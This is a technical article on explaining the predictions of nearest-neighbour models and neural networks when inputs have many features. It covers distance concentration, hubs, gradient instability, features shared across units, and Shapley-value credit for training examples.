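# Explaining the predictions of nearest-neighbour models and neural networks when inputs have many features

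## The two kinds of model and what counts as an explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction. It might use a loan application to predict whether the applicant will repay, or a camera image to predict which way a robot should turn. Nearest-neighbour models and neural networks are two families of such models. A nearest-neighbour model keeps its training examples and bases its prediction on the ones most similar to the new input. A neural network passes the input through layers of arithmetic that use numbers learned in training, and it does not use the examples after training.

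Explaining a prediction means giving a person an account of why the model made it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people want explanations because what training optimises, usually accuracy on test data, differs from what they need when they use the model. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, but an explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk might have.

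### States and state spaces

A *state* is one input to a model, written as a list of $d$ feature values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For an agent (a system that chooses actions), the state is the situation the agent is in. The *state space* is the set of all states the model could receive, and its dimension is $d$. The state space is $\mathbb{R}^d$ if every feature is a real number and $\{0,1\}^d$ if every feature is a yes or a no.

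A row in a table is a small input. Lipton lists some of the features that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses: the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. Anyone can read such a row and know what each entry means. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is much larger, with one feature for each of its 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if every pixel is rounded to black or white, the state space contains $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. An agent's colour camera produces still larger inputs. Each pixel has three colour values, so a view of $H \times W$ pixels has $3HW$ features, and even a coarse 100 × 100 view has 30,000. Unlike an entry in the FICO row, the red value of one pixel means nothing to a person by itself.

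### How a nearest-neighbour model predicts

Nearest-neighbour models are *instance-based*, meaning they keep their training examples and predict by comparing a new state with them. The standard one is the *k-nearest-neighbour model*, or k-NN, whose designer chooses a distance function and a whole number $k$. The tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) divides prediction into two stages, first finding the $k$ nearest training examples and then combining their labels.

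A common family of distances between states $x$ and $z$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x,z) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and with $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute differences. For yes-or-no features the usual choice is Hamming distance, the number of features on which two states differ.

Write $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ training examples closest to $x$. For classification, the model returns the commonest class in $N_k(x)$. For regression, where the prediction is a number, it returns the average of the neighbours' values, which Stanford University's *K-nearest neighbors* writes (in slightly different letters) as

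$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i.$$

Some versions give closer neighbours more weight, for instance one divided by their distance.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction with two classes and an odd $k$ in terms of a ball that grows around the input $x$. The model predicts whichever class first has $(k+1)/2$ training examples inside the ball. If both classes reach that number at the same radius, the paper's rule is to predict the positive class.

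The choice of distance, including the units of each feature, can change a nearest-neighbour model's prediction. Suppose an invented loan applicant has a debt ratio of 0.30, one late payment and accounts that average 96 months old. The model has stored two past borrowers. Borrower A repaid, and had a debt ratio of 0.35, one late payment and accounts that averaged 84 months. Borrower B defaulted, and had a debt ratio of 0.90, six late payments and accounts that averaged 95 months. In Euclidean distance the applicant is 12.0 from A and 5.1 from B, so a model with $k = 1$ predicts default. If account age is measured in years instead, the distances become 1.0 and 5.0, and the model predicts repayment for the same applicant.

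A small $k$ lets one mislabelled example decide a prediction, while a large $k$ starts to include examples from other classes in the neighbourhood. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Hazard, Fusting and colleagues, 2019) lists both problems among the known difficulties of k-NN, along with feature scaling and distances that become hard to tell apart as the number of features grows.

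### How a neural network predicts

A neural network is a function built from layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another. Starting from $h_0 = x$, layer $l$ of a basic network computes

$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l).$$

Here $W_l$ is a table of learned weights, $b_l$ is a list of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear step, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $\sigma$, all the layers together would compute just a single weighted sum. The last layer usually omits $\sigma$ or uses a different step, and it outputs a score for each class or a single number.

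Training a neural network adjusts its weights and offsets until the outputs fit the training examples, so the computation happens before the first prediction. In k-NN, almost all of it happens when the model makes a prediction. The textbook section *Case-Based Reasoning*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, places k-NN at one extreme of machine learning for this reason.

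The list $h_l$ is the state's *embedding* at layer $l$. A network might turn 784 pixels into 128 numbers, and two images that differ in hundreds of pixels may have almost the same embedding if the later layers handle them alike. Embeddings also let us combine the two kinds of model. Lipton describes a method, which he credits to Caruana and colleagues (1999), that finds a state's nearest neighbours among a trained network's embeddings and presents them as examples that the network treats as similar.

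The *gradient* is the other piece of machinery that explanation methods borrow. For an output $f(x)$ it is the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla f(x) = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big),$$

and its entry $i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ rises slightly. For a small change $\delta$ to the state, $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$. One backward pass through the layers yields all $d$ entries, so gradients are cheap even for large images. Plain k-NN offers nothing comparable. A small enough step usually leaves the set of neighbours as it was, and the prediction stays flat until the step crosses a boundary and the prediction jumps.

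### Three questions about one prediction

People who ask for an explanation may want to know which features mattered. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a score for its part in the prediction. A related kind of explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

They may instead want to know which training examples mattered, and an *example-based explanation* shows them some of these. Or they may want to know what change to the input would change the prediction. A *counterfactual explanation* is an input as close as possible to the original that receives a different prediction. Barceló and colleagues give one for a model with $k = 1$ that classifies black-and-white MNIST images of 4s and 9s. The model correctly classified a test image as a 4. The closest image that it classifies as a 9 differs in 13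 of the 784 pixels.

The answers can differ. For example, old accounts might contribute the most to an applicant's score, while the smallest change that would lead to a different decision is a change in the debt ratio.

Some models supply the feature scores as a by-product. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution is its weight times its value, and the contributions add up to the prediction (apart from a constant). Neither k-NN nor a neural network contains such a list of contributions. In a network, the first layer already mixes the features together, and each later layer mixes the results again. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, far more than anyone can follow. The gradient describes the network only close to one input,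 and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of important pixels.

In k-NN, the squared Euclidean distance to a neighbour is a sum over features, but each feature's share measures only how much the two examples differ on it. The applicant and borrower A had the same number of late payments, so that feature added zero to the distance between them. Yet when age is measured in years, late payments are most of the reason A was closer than B. A score for late payments therefore has to take account of the examples that were not selected as neighbours as well as those that were.

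The question of which training examples mattered seems much easier to answer for k-NN than for a neural network. k-NN selects $k$ examples, and only their labels enter the vote. A neural network spreads the effect of its training examples over all its weights and keeps no record of which example changed which weight. Even for k-NN, though, "which examples mattered" has more than one meaning. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) examines what would happen to a prediction if the displayed examples were removed from the training set. The next-nearest examples would then vote in their place. If these had the same labels, the prediction would stay the same, even though all the examples offered as its explanation were gone.

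### The claim that k-NN explains itself

A k-NN prediction already identifies the neighbours it is based on, so writers often describe k-NN as "self-interpretable". Hazard and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace a decision directly to the training data that caused it, and that k-NN usually permits this. They worked at Diveplane, a company that sells the technology, but they acknowledge the method's difficulties. *Methods Overview* considers a k-NN-like model for images and says that showing the $k$ similar images fully explains its prediction. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* describes neural networks as opaque and k-NN as interpretable through its similar cases, and tries to combine the two.

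Barceló and colleagues consider it overly simplistic to call k-NN interpretable because its neighbours explain its predictions. Drawing on Lipton and Molnar, they argue that neighbours explain something only if a person can understand single examples and their features. Lipton calls the general form of this condition decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily engineered features don't meet this condition. He also asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and concludes that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same standard, k-NN is not always transparent either.

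The condition is harder to meet for some kinds of data than for others. A person can take in a 784-pixel digit at a glance because the pixels form a picture. A table row of 784 laboratory measurements can't be read that way, and five neighbouring rows add 3,920 more numbers. Some difficulty remains even with pictures. In the example of the 4 and the 9, the neighbour behind the original prediction is another image of a 4. A viewer will find that reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't classify the test image as a 9. The 13 pixels address that question, but finding them takes a separate computation.

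The claim is correct about tracing, because k-NN can list the examples that voted however many features there are. The usefulness of that list depends on the states, and k-NN guarantees nothing about them.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

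Usefulness is separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can help people while being false about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but useless to people, and much the same is true of five neighbours with 30,000 features each.

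How useful an explanation is depends on its purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses for explanations, including learning to make better decisions, checking whether the explainer has understood the matter, and assigning blame. One purpose, helping people predict a model's results, can be tested directly in experiments. *Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, includes a definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently make such predictions.

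Faithfulness needs to be tested separately, even for models considered interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg write that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise". They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it makes sense to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and region of the state space. Researchers cannot measure this directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, describes the field as relying on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

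Human judgement is a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since people tend to favour explanations that match their own reasons. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. An attribution that highlights the road would be right about the network but would score worse when compared with a hand-drawn outline of the car. To avoid relying on human judgement, their *deletion test* removes features in order of attributed importance and records how fast the prediction changes. A steep early fall counts in the attribution's favour, although removing features can itself introduce misleading evidence.

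## Why explanation gets harder as the number of features grows

As the number of features grows, the distances k-NN uses can become so similar that the nearest training examples are hardly nearer than all the others. A list of neighbours then explains little, even though the model did use it. A neural network avoids this problem because it doesn't compare a new input with stored examples, but the problem returns if someone looks for neighbours among its embeddings. Neural networks are hard to explain for other reasons, some related to the number of features and some to the number of layers.

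### Distances become nearly equal

Suppose each feature is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two such states $x$ and $z$ is a sum of $d$ terms $(x_i - z_i)^2$, each with mean 2 and variance 8. The means and variances of independent terms add, so the sum has mean $2d$ and variance $8d$. Taking the square root, as Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, does for the general case, gives

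$$\text{mean distance} \approx \sqrt{2d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2\sqrt{2d}} = 1.$$

As features are added, the average distance between points grows while the spread around it stays about the same, which is called *distance concentration*. With 3 features, distances average about 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.95. With 300 features, they average about 24.5 with a standard deviation of 1. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) sampled 10,000 distances between points with 300 features and found none below 20.

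The effect also appears with fewer features and other distributions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports distances for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Two points are 2.87 apart on average, and the median distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour is 1.97, so the nearest neighbour is typically more than two-thirds as far away as an average point.

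Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, published in 1999, give a general condition for concentration. Let $D$ be the distance from a random new state to a random stored example, and let $p$ be any positive constant. The condition is

$$\lim_{d \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^p)}{(\mathbb{E}[D^p])^2} = 0.$$

Gaussian features meet it, because with $p = 2$ the ratio is $8d/(2d)^2 = 2/d$. If the condition holds and the number of stored examples stays fixed, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

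$$P\big(D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\, D_{\min}\big) \to 1,$$

where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances to the nearest and farthest examples. To prove this, divide every $D^p$ by its average. The condition forces each ratio towards 1, so the smallest and largest ratios also approach 1.

The condition can hold even when the features are not independent. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, every feature correlates with every other. Their theorem doesn't give the number of features at which the effect starts to matter, so Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations, in which near and far examples could become hard to tell apart by distance with as few as 10 to 15 features. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) compares the nearest example with the average one instead of the farthest and reaches the same conclusion.

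Beyer and colleagues call a search *unstable* for a given $\varepsilon$ if most stored examples lie within $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the distance to the nearest one. Among 1,000 stored examples with Gaussian features, extending the search from a typical new state 15% beyond the nearest example ($\varepsilon = 0.15$) usually adds one example or none when there are 3 features, but roughly 700 when there are 300.

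When inputs have many features, a small error in the input can change which stored examples are nearest. Two examples swap places in the ranking when the error more than closes the gap between their distances from the input. Swaps also happen with 3 features, but the replacement is usually one of the few other examples that were already close. With 300 features there are hundreds of possible replacements, and they may have little in common with the examples they displace. If the replacements have the same labels, the prediction stays the same, but a person who asks for an explanation twice, with slightly different sensor readings, could receive two quite different lists of examples.

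### Neighbourhoods stop being local

Concentration is about how distances compare with one another. A related problem is how much of the state space a neighbourhood has to cover before it contains any data. Suppose the training data fill a cube with sides of length 1 evenly, and we want a smaller cube that holds 1% of them. Its side $s$ must satisfy $s^d = 0.01$, so

$$s = 0.01^{1/d}.$$

A cube containing 1% of evenly spread data spans 10% of each axis with 2 features, 63% with 10 features and about 95% with 100. If a lender had 100 evenly spread features for each applicant, the 1% of past borrowers in such a cube could have almost any income, debt or age, so calling them "borrowers like you" would be misleading.

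Collecting more data does not help for long. To keep the same number of examples in a cube that spans 10% of each axis, the lender would need ten times as much data for every feature it added. Similarly, Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse*, finds that a version of k-NN that uses approximate neighbours needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension to keep approaching the lowest possible error. Pestov describes the setting as artificial, because the data are drawn at random from high-dimensional distributions.

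### Irrelevant features choose the neighbours

Plain k-NN gives every feature a say in the distance, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the outcome. Suppose stored borrower A matches a new applicant exactly on the features that matter, and borrower B differs by 3 units on one of them. B's squared distance is then larger by 9. Now add 100 irrelevant features, each an independent standard Gaussian. They add about 200 to each squared distance, give or take 28. The amounts they add for A and for B differ from each other by a random quantity with standard deviation

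$$\sqrt{12 \times 100} \approx 35,$$

and this buries the real gap of 9. A remains the closer borrower only about 60% of the time, when a coin toss would manage 50%. With 10 irrelevant features the figure is about 79%, and with 1,000 it is about 53%. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, derive a general formula that also allows for noise in the relevant features, and for 100 features it gives almost the same 60%.

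The explanation gets worse along with the prediction. The model may show B as the applicant's nearest neighbour because the two happen to match on dozens of features that are irrelevant to repayment. The list of neighbours is faithful, since the model did use B to make the prediction. But a loan officer who compares the applicant with B on debt and late payments will see a poor match, and the list doesn't show why the model chose B.

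### Hubs

High-dimensional data also tend to contain *hubs*, training examples that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain in *GICDM* how hubs arise with Gaussian features. In high dimensions, two independent points lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre of the data. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between them is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. An example slightly closer to the centre than the others is therefore slightly closer to all the other points. Because all the distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to make it a nearest neighbour of many points.

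Salvy and colleagues follow earlier work in attributing hubs to uneven density rather than to high dimension alone, since a point's neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser. When they spread points evenly over the surface of a sphere, so that no point was more central than another, the hubs disappeared. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the unevenness.

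They also measured hubs in the embeddings that several networks compute for standard image collections. For each image, they counted how many other images had it among their five nearest neighbours. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of images would appear as neighbours a little over twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% would never appear. The mildest case was the network DINOv2's embeddings of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the top 1% appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10% never appeared. The worst case was an older network, VGG16, on a set of bedroom photographs, where the top 1% appeared 16.6 times as often and 31% never appeared.

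As the number of features grows, a few examples are repeatedly offered as the reason for unrelated predictions, while many others almost never appear. A user who saw the same photograph used to explain the predictions for dozens of different images would be right to doubt that it explained much about any of them.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. They took the embeddings of 50,000 short stretches of text from each of three collections and found neighbours by Euclidean distance. The hubs were neighbours of texts with quite different meanings. When they compared the models' vocabulary entries in the same way, most of the hubs were junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces. Someone who explains a language model by showing the nearest training texts in its embeddings could therefore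 get the same texts for inputs with quite different meanings.

A hub can also be legitimate. To make a prediction, a language model compares the text so far with every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs in this comparison too, but these hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often the right answer. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia was correct 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it wasn't.

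The choice of distance makes some difference. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) studied software that searches for neighbours by moving through a graph of stored examples. Under Euclidean distance, searches visited some examples far more than others as the dimension grew. Under cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, they saw no dramatic imbalance even with 1,536 dimensions. Salvy and colleagues scaled every image embedding to the same length, which makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours as cosine distance does, but this only reduced the share that never appeared from 20% to 12% on average.

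A correction called ICDM worked much better in their tests. It repeatedly rescales distances until every example is about equally far from its neighbours, and it reduced the share of examples that never appear among another example's nearest neighbours to about zero. Anyone using such a correction for explanations should also apply it to the model, because otherwise the explanation may show examples that did not contribute to the prediction.

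### When neighbours remain informative

According to Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, claims that nearest-neighbour search is meaningless in high dimensions rest on over-restrictive assumptions. Beyer and colleagues themselves describe exceptions. If each state has the same value for all its features, the data lie on a diagonal line, and finding a neighbour is a one-dimensional problem however many features there are. Distances also stay useful if the data form well-separated clusters and the new state falls inside one of them, because the examples in that cluster are clearly closer than the rest. Distances within the cluster may still concentrate, in which case Beyer and colleagues say the proper answer is the whole cluster, because the single nearest example means little.

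The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The diagonal line has many features but an intrinsic dimension of 1. Images of handwritten digits are a less extreme case. They have 784 pixels, but much of the variation among images of one digit comes from a few factors, such as slant, stroke width and loop size. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that many real datasets with many features have low intrinsic dimension, which greatly weakens concentration. It also notes that k-NN still classifies reasonably well in high dimensions, whereas full concentration would make its predictions random.

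Vandaele and colleagues add that neighbours can be correct even when distances concentrate. They treat each observed state as a true state plus noise, and ask whether the noisy data give the same neighbour as the true data would. For two candidate neighbours, this depends on how fast the gap between their true squared distances grows with $d$. If the gap grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, the chance of choosing the right candidate approaches 50%, but if it grows faster, the right candidate is almost always chosen.

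For example, suppose there are 10,000 features with standard Gaussian noise in each, and that before noise the new state's true neighbour is closer than a rival by 1,000 in squared distance. After noise, the squared distances are about 20,000 and 21,000. The distances themselves differ by only 2.5%, so the two are almost indistinguishable by the usual measure of contrast. However, the random variation in the gap between the squared distances has a standard deviation of only about 360, so the ranking is correct more than 99% of the time. Extra features hurt k-NN when they add noise without enough signal, but a thousand features that each carry a little relevant information can make the neighbours more reliable.

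A designer can also change how distance is measured. Vandaele and colleagues describe biological cells using the activity of 1,770 genes, and projecting these data onto two dimensions produced neighbours that followed the cells' development much better. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, describe distances that neural networks or decision trees learn from data. They also suggest examining the neighbours behind a model's mistake, because these often give clues about what is wrong with the features or the distance.

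These remedies have drawbacks. Salvy and colleagues report that hubs depend on the data's intrinsic dimension, so compressing the data does not remove them unless it also discards information. A learned distance may produce much better neighbours, but it makes their selection harder to explain. The loan officer could check by hand a distance computed from debt ratios and late payments. If a network has turned each borrower into 128 unnamed numbers, however, explaining why A is near the applicant requires explaining the network.

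### Unstable neighbours and unreadable neighbours

Distance concentration and the length of the examples are separate problems. Five patients whose rows of laboratory measurements are too long for a doctor to read may still be stable neighbours if they all belong to a tight cluster with the same rare disease. Five rows with 15 unrelated features each are short enough to read, but according to Beyer and colleagues' simulations, they may be hardly closer to the new input than the rest of the data.

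The two problems need different solutions. Using a better distance measure or removing noisy features can make the neighbours more stable. Long examples need a summary, such as the few features that made them neighbours, but that summary is another explanation and could be unfaithful. Showing more neighbours may make an unstable list more representative, but it gives the doctor more to read.

### A gradient describes one region

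A neural network can learn to ignore irrelevant features by giving them small weights, so it does not have k-NN's problem with them. Its difficulties start with the shape of the function it computes. In a network whose non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit (one entry of a layer's output) is either on or off for a given state. While every unit keeps its setting, the whole network is a linear function,

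$$f(x) = a \cdot x + c,$$

and its gradient is the constant list $a$. When a unit switches on or off, $a$ and $c$ can change. The state space is thus divided into regions, each with its own linear function. A gradient describes the network exactly within one region and guarantees nothing about the next. It can also be close to zero just because the output has levelled off.

One feature is enough to see how layers multiply the regions. Write $\mathrm{relu}(u)$ for the larger of $u$ and 0, and let one layer with two units compute

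$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output of $g$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Feeding the output into a second copy of $g$ gives four linear pieces with slopes of 4 and −4. Ten copies in a row give 1,024 pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. Moving the input by a thousandth can then reverse the gradient, so the explanation "raising this feature raises the output" may not hold even for inputs that close together.

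I built this network to be as jagged as possible, and ordinary networks are much smoother.

Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the average number of linear regions a straight line crosses in the input space of a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of units.

Gradients can differ greatly between regions even when there are few regions. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi and colleagues computed the gradients of untrained networks with a single input number at closely spaced inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, but in a network with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with almost no relation between neighbouring inputs. The correlation between gradients fell exponentially with depth in standard networks, but much more slowly in networks with skip connections,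 which add a layer's input to its output.

They were concerned that such gradients make training difficult. Training also changes the gradients, so the result doesn't show that every deep network has meaningless gradients. It does give a reason to expect the unstable pixel maps that Lipton warned about. Two such maps could disagree and still both be faithful to the network, each at the input it explains.

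Having many features also makes explanation harder because small changes to each one can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose an image has 30,000 features and the gradient has size 0.001 in every one. Changing a single feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.00001, too little to notice. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the output, raises it by 0.3 if the gradient stays the same. A ranking of single features would not show this, because no feature has much effect alone.

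### Units that share features

Looking inside the network for more meaningful quantities than pixels runs into another difficulty, because one unit need not stand for one thing. Suppose a layer measures how strongly an image suggests wheels, $a$, and windows, $b$, and stores them in two units as

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b.$$

A high value of $h_1$ could mean wheels, windows or both. The amount of wheel is $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, which neither unit gives alone. Later layers can easily recover it with a weighted sum, so training does not particularly favour representing wheels and windows in separate units.

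A layer can represent more features than it has units. Lopez Fune shows that the cosine of the angle between two random lists of $m$ numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$. In a layer with 1,000 units this is about 0.03, so the layer has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are almost perpendicular. If each direction stands for a feature and only a few features are present at once, they interfere with each other very little. The same geometry that makes neighbours hard to tell apart therefore lets a network store many features. But anyone explaining the network has to find the right directions before interpreting them, and can't find them by listing the most active units.

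### Removing features creates unfamiliar states

Another way to find out which features matter is to remove some and see how the prediction changes. Removing them one at a time isn't enough if features can stand in for each other. If a network recognises a car from either its wheels or its windows, the prediction changes only when both are hidden.

An input with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets of features that could be removed, which is about a million for 20 features and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Methods that rely on removing features therefore test a small sample of subsets or make assumptions about how features combine.

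A network also needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing it, perhaps with zero, an average or a value from another example. The result may be an *off-distribution state*, an input unlike those the model was trained on. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is an obvious case. A less obvious one is an impossible loan application, such as one from a 20-year-old whose accounts average 25 years old.

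A simple calculation shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose the features are yes-or-no answers that come in pairs, and the two answers in a pair always agree in real data. Each pair is equally likely to be yes or no. Now pick a random subset of features and replace them with the values from another random example. For any one pair, there is a one-in-two chance that the subset contains exactly one of its features, and then a one-in-two chance that the answers disagree. The pair therefore survives with probability 3/4, and the whole state remains possible with probability

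$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With 20 features, about 6% of the resulting states could occur in real data. With 100 features, fewer than one in a million could.

Training puts little constraint on what a network outputs for inputs unlike its training data. If blacking out a dog's head lowers the score for "dog", the head may have mattered, or the network may be reacting to the black patch. Retraining the network on inputs with missing features adds such inputs to the training data, but it also produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

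### Dimension and depth

Two extreme models help separate the effects of features from those of layers. The ten-layer network built from copies of $g$ has only one feature, so there are no inputs to rank or subsets to test, but its gradient is almost useless beyond a tiny interval. A linear model with 30,000 features is hard to explain because the explanation has 30,000 entries. Its gradient is the same everywhere, and its weights give the contributions directly, without a search through subsets.

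Shattered gradients are mainly a problem of depth, and skip connections reduce them without changing the number of features. The number of subsets and the share of impossible states grow with the number of features, whatever the depth. This growth makes explanation hardest when the network combines features in non-linear ways, because the effect of removing one feature then depends on which others remain. The extent to which features share units depends more on how many things the network has to represent and how many units it has to do so.

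These problems have different remedies. Grouping the 784 pixels of a digit into 49 square patches cuts the number of subsets from about $10^{236}$ to about $6 \times 10^{14}$ and gives a person fewer scores to read, but it doesn't make the gradient steadier. Averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image can make them steadier, but it still leaves 784 scores, which describe the network's average behaviour around the image rather than its behaviour at the image itself.

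## Which features and training examples decide a nearest-neighbour vote

A k-NN prediction can be explained by listing the $k$ examples that voted, but the list gives them all equal credit and leaves out the examples that would have voted in their place. A fuller explanation divides the credit among all the stored examples. Dividing the credit among features requires a different calculation that compares neighbours from both classes.

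### Sharing credit among training examples

In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) set out to divide the income from a model among the people who supplied its training data. They give each example its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the average change in the model's score when the example is added to the training data, if examples are added one at a time in random order.

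The score of a set $S$ of examples, for a state whose correct class is $y$, is

$$v(S) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest examples in } S \text{ that have class } y}{k}.$$

If fewer than $k$ examples have arrived, they all vote, but the divisor is still $k$. When the correct class is unknown, we can explain a prediction by using the predicted class as $y$. The values then measure support for the prediction.

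Computing Shapley values directly means scoring all $2^N$ subsets of $N$ training examples. For k-NN there is a much shorter way. Number the examples from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, $N$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has class $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $N \ge k$, the exact values are

$$s_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{k} \cdot \frac{\min(k, i)}{i}.$$

The second formula comes from swapping example $i$ for example $i+1$. No other example lies between them in the ranking, so the swap changes the score only if their labels differ and fewer than $k$ nearer examples have already arrived. In a random order, the number of the $i - 1$ nearer examples that have already arrived is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i - 1$. It is below $k$ with probability $\min(k,i)/i$, and in that case the swap changes the score by $1/k$ if the labels differ.

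For each new state, the method sorts the examples by distance and then computes every value in one pass from the farthest to the nearest, which takes $O(N \log N)$ time in total. The number of features affects only the time needed to compute the distances. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to 10 million examples and found it up to a thousand times faster than estimating the values from randomly sampled orderings of the examples.

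Suppose $k = 1$ and there are three examples, A, B and C, ordered from nearest to farthest. A and C have the right label, and B has the wrong one. The recursion starts with C, whose value is 1/3. B's value is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and A's is $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. We can check these values by listing all six orders in which the examples can arrive and the change in score at each arrival.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
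|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The values add up to 1, the score of the full model. B's value is negative because, in the last order, adding B turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

C never votes in the full model because A is always nearer. Its credit comes from the two orders in which it is added first and is briefly the only neighbour. The farthest example gets credit in the same way for any $k$ and any number of examples $N$. It votes only if it is among the first $k$ examples added, which has probability $k/N$. If its label is right, it then adds $1/k$ to the score, so its value is $1/N$.

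The recursion also gives equal values to consecutive examples in the ranking that have the same label. If all $N$ examples have the right label, each is worth $1/N$, whether it voted or not. The values therefore show how much each example would help if any of the others might be missing, not which examples the model used. An auditor who wants to know which records produced a decision needs the list of voters. Finding harmful records requires the values, because a mislabelled example can do damage without being among the voters for a given state.

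### The score for small sets

Most of C's credit depends on a convention for scoring models that nobody would use, those with fewer than $k$ training examples. With $k = 5$, Jia and colleagues' method gives a model only 1/5 if it has a single training example and that example votes correctly. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) instead divides by the number of votes cast and scores a model with no examples as a random guess.

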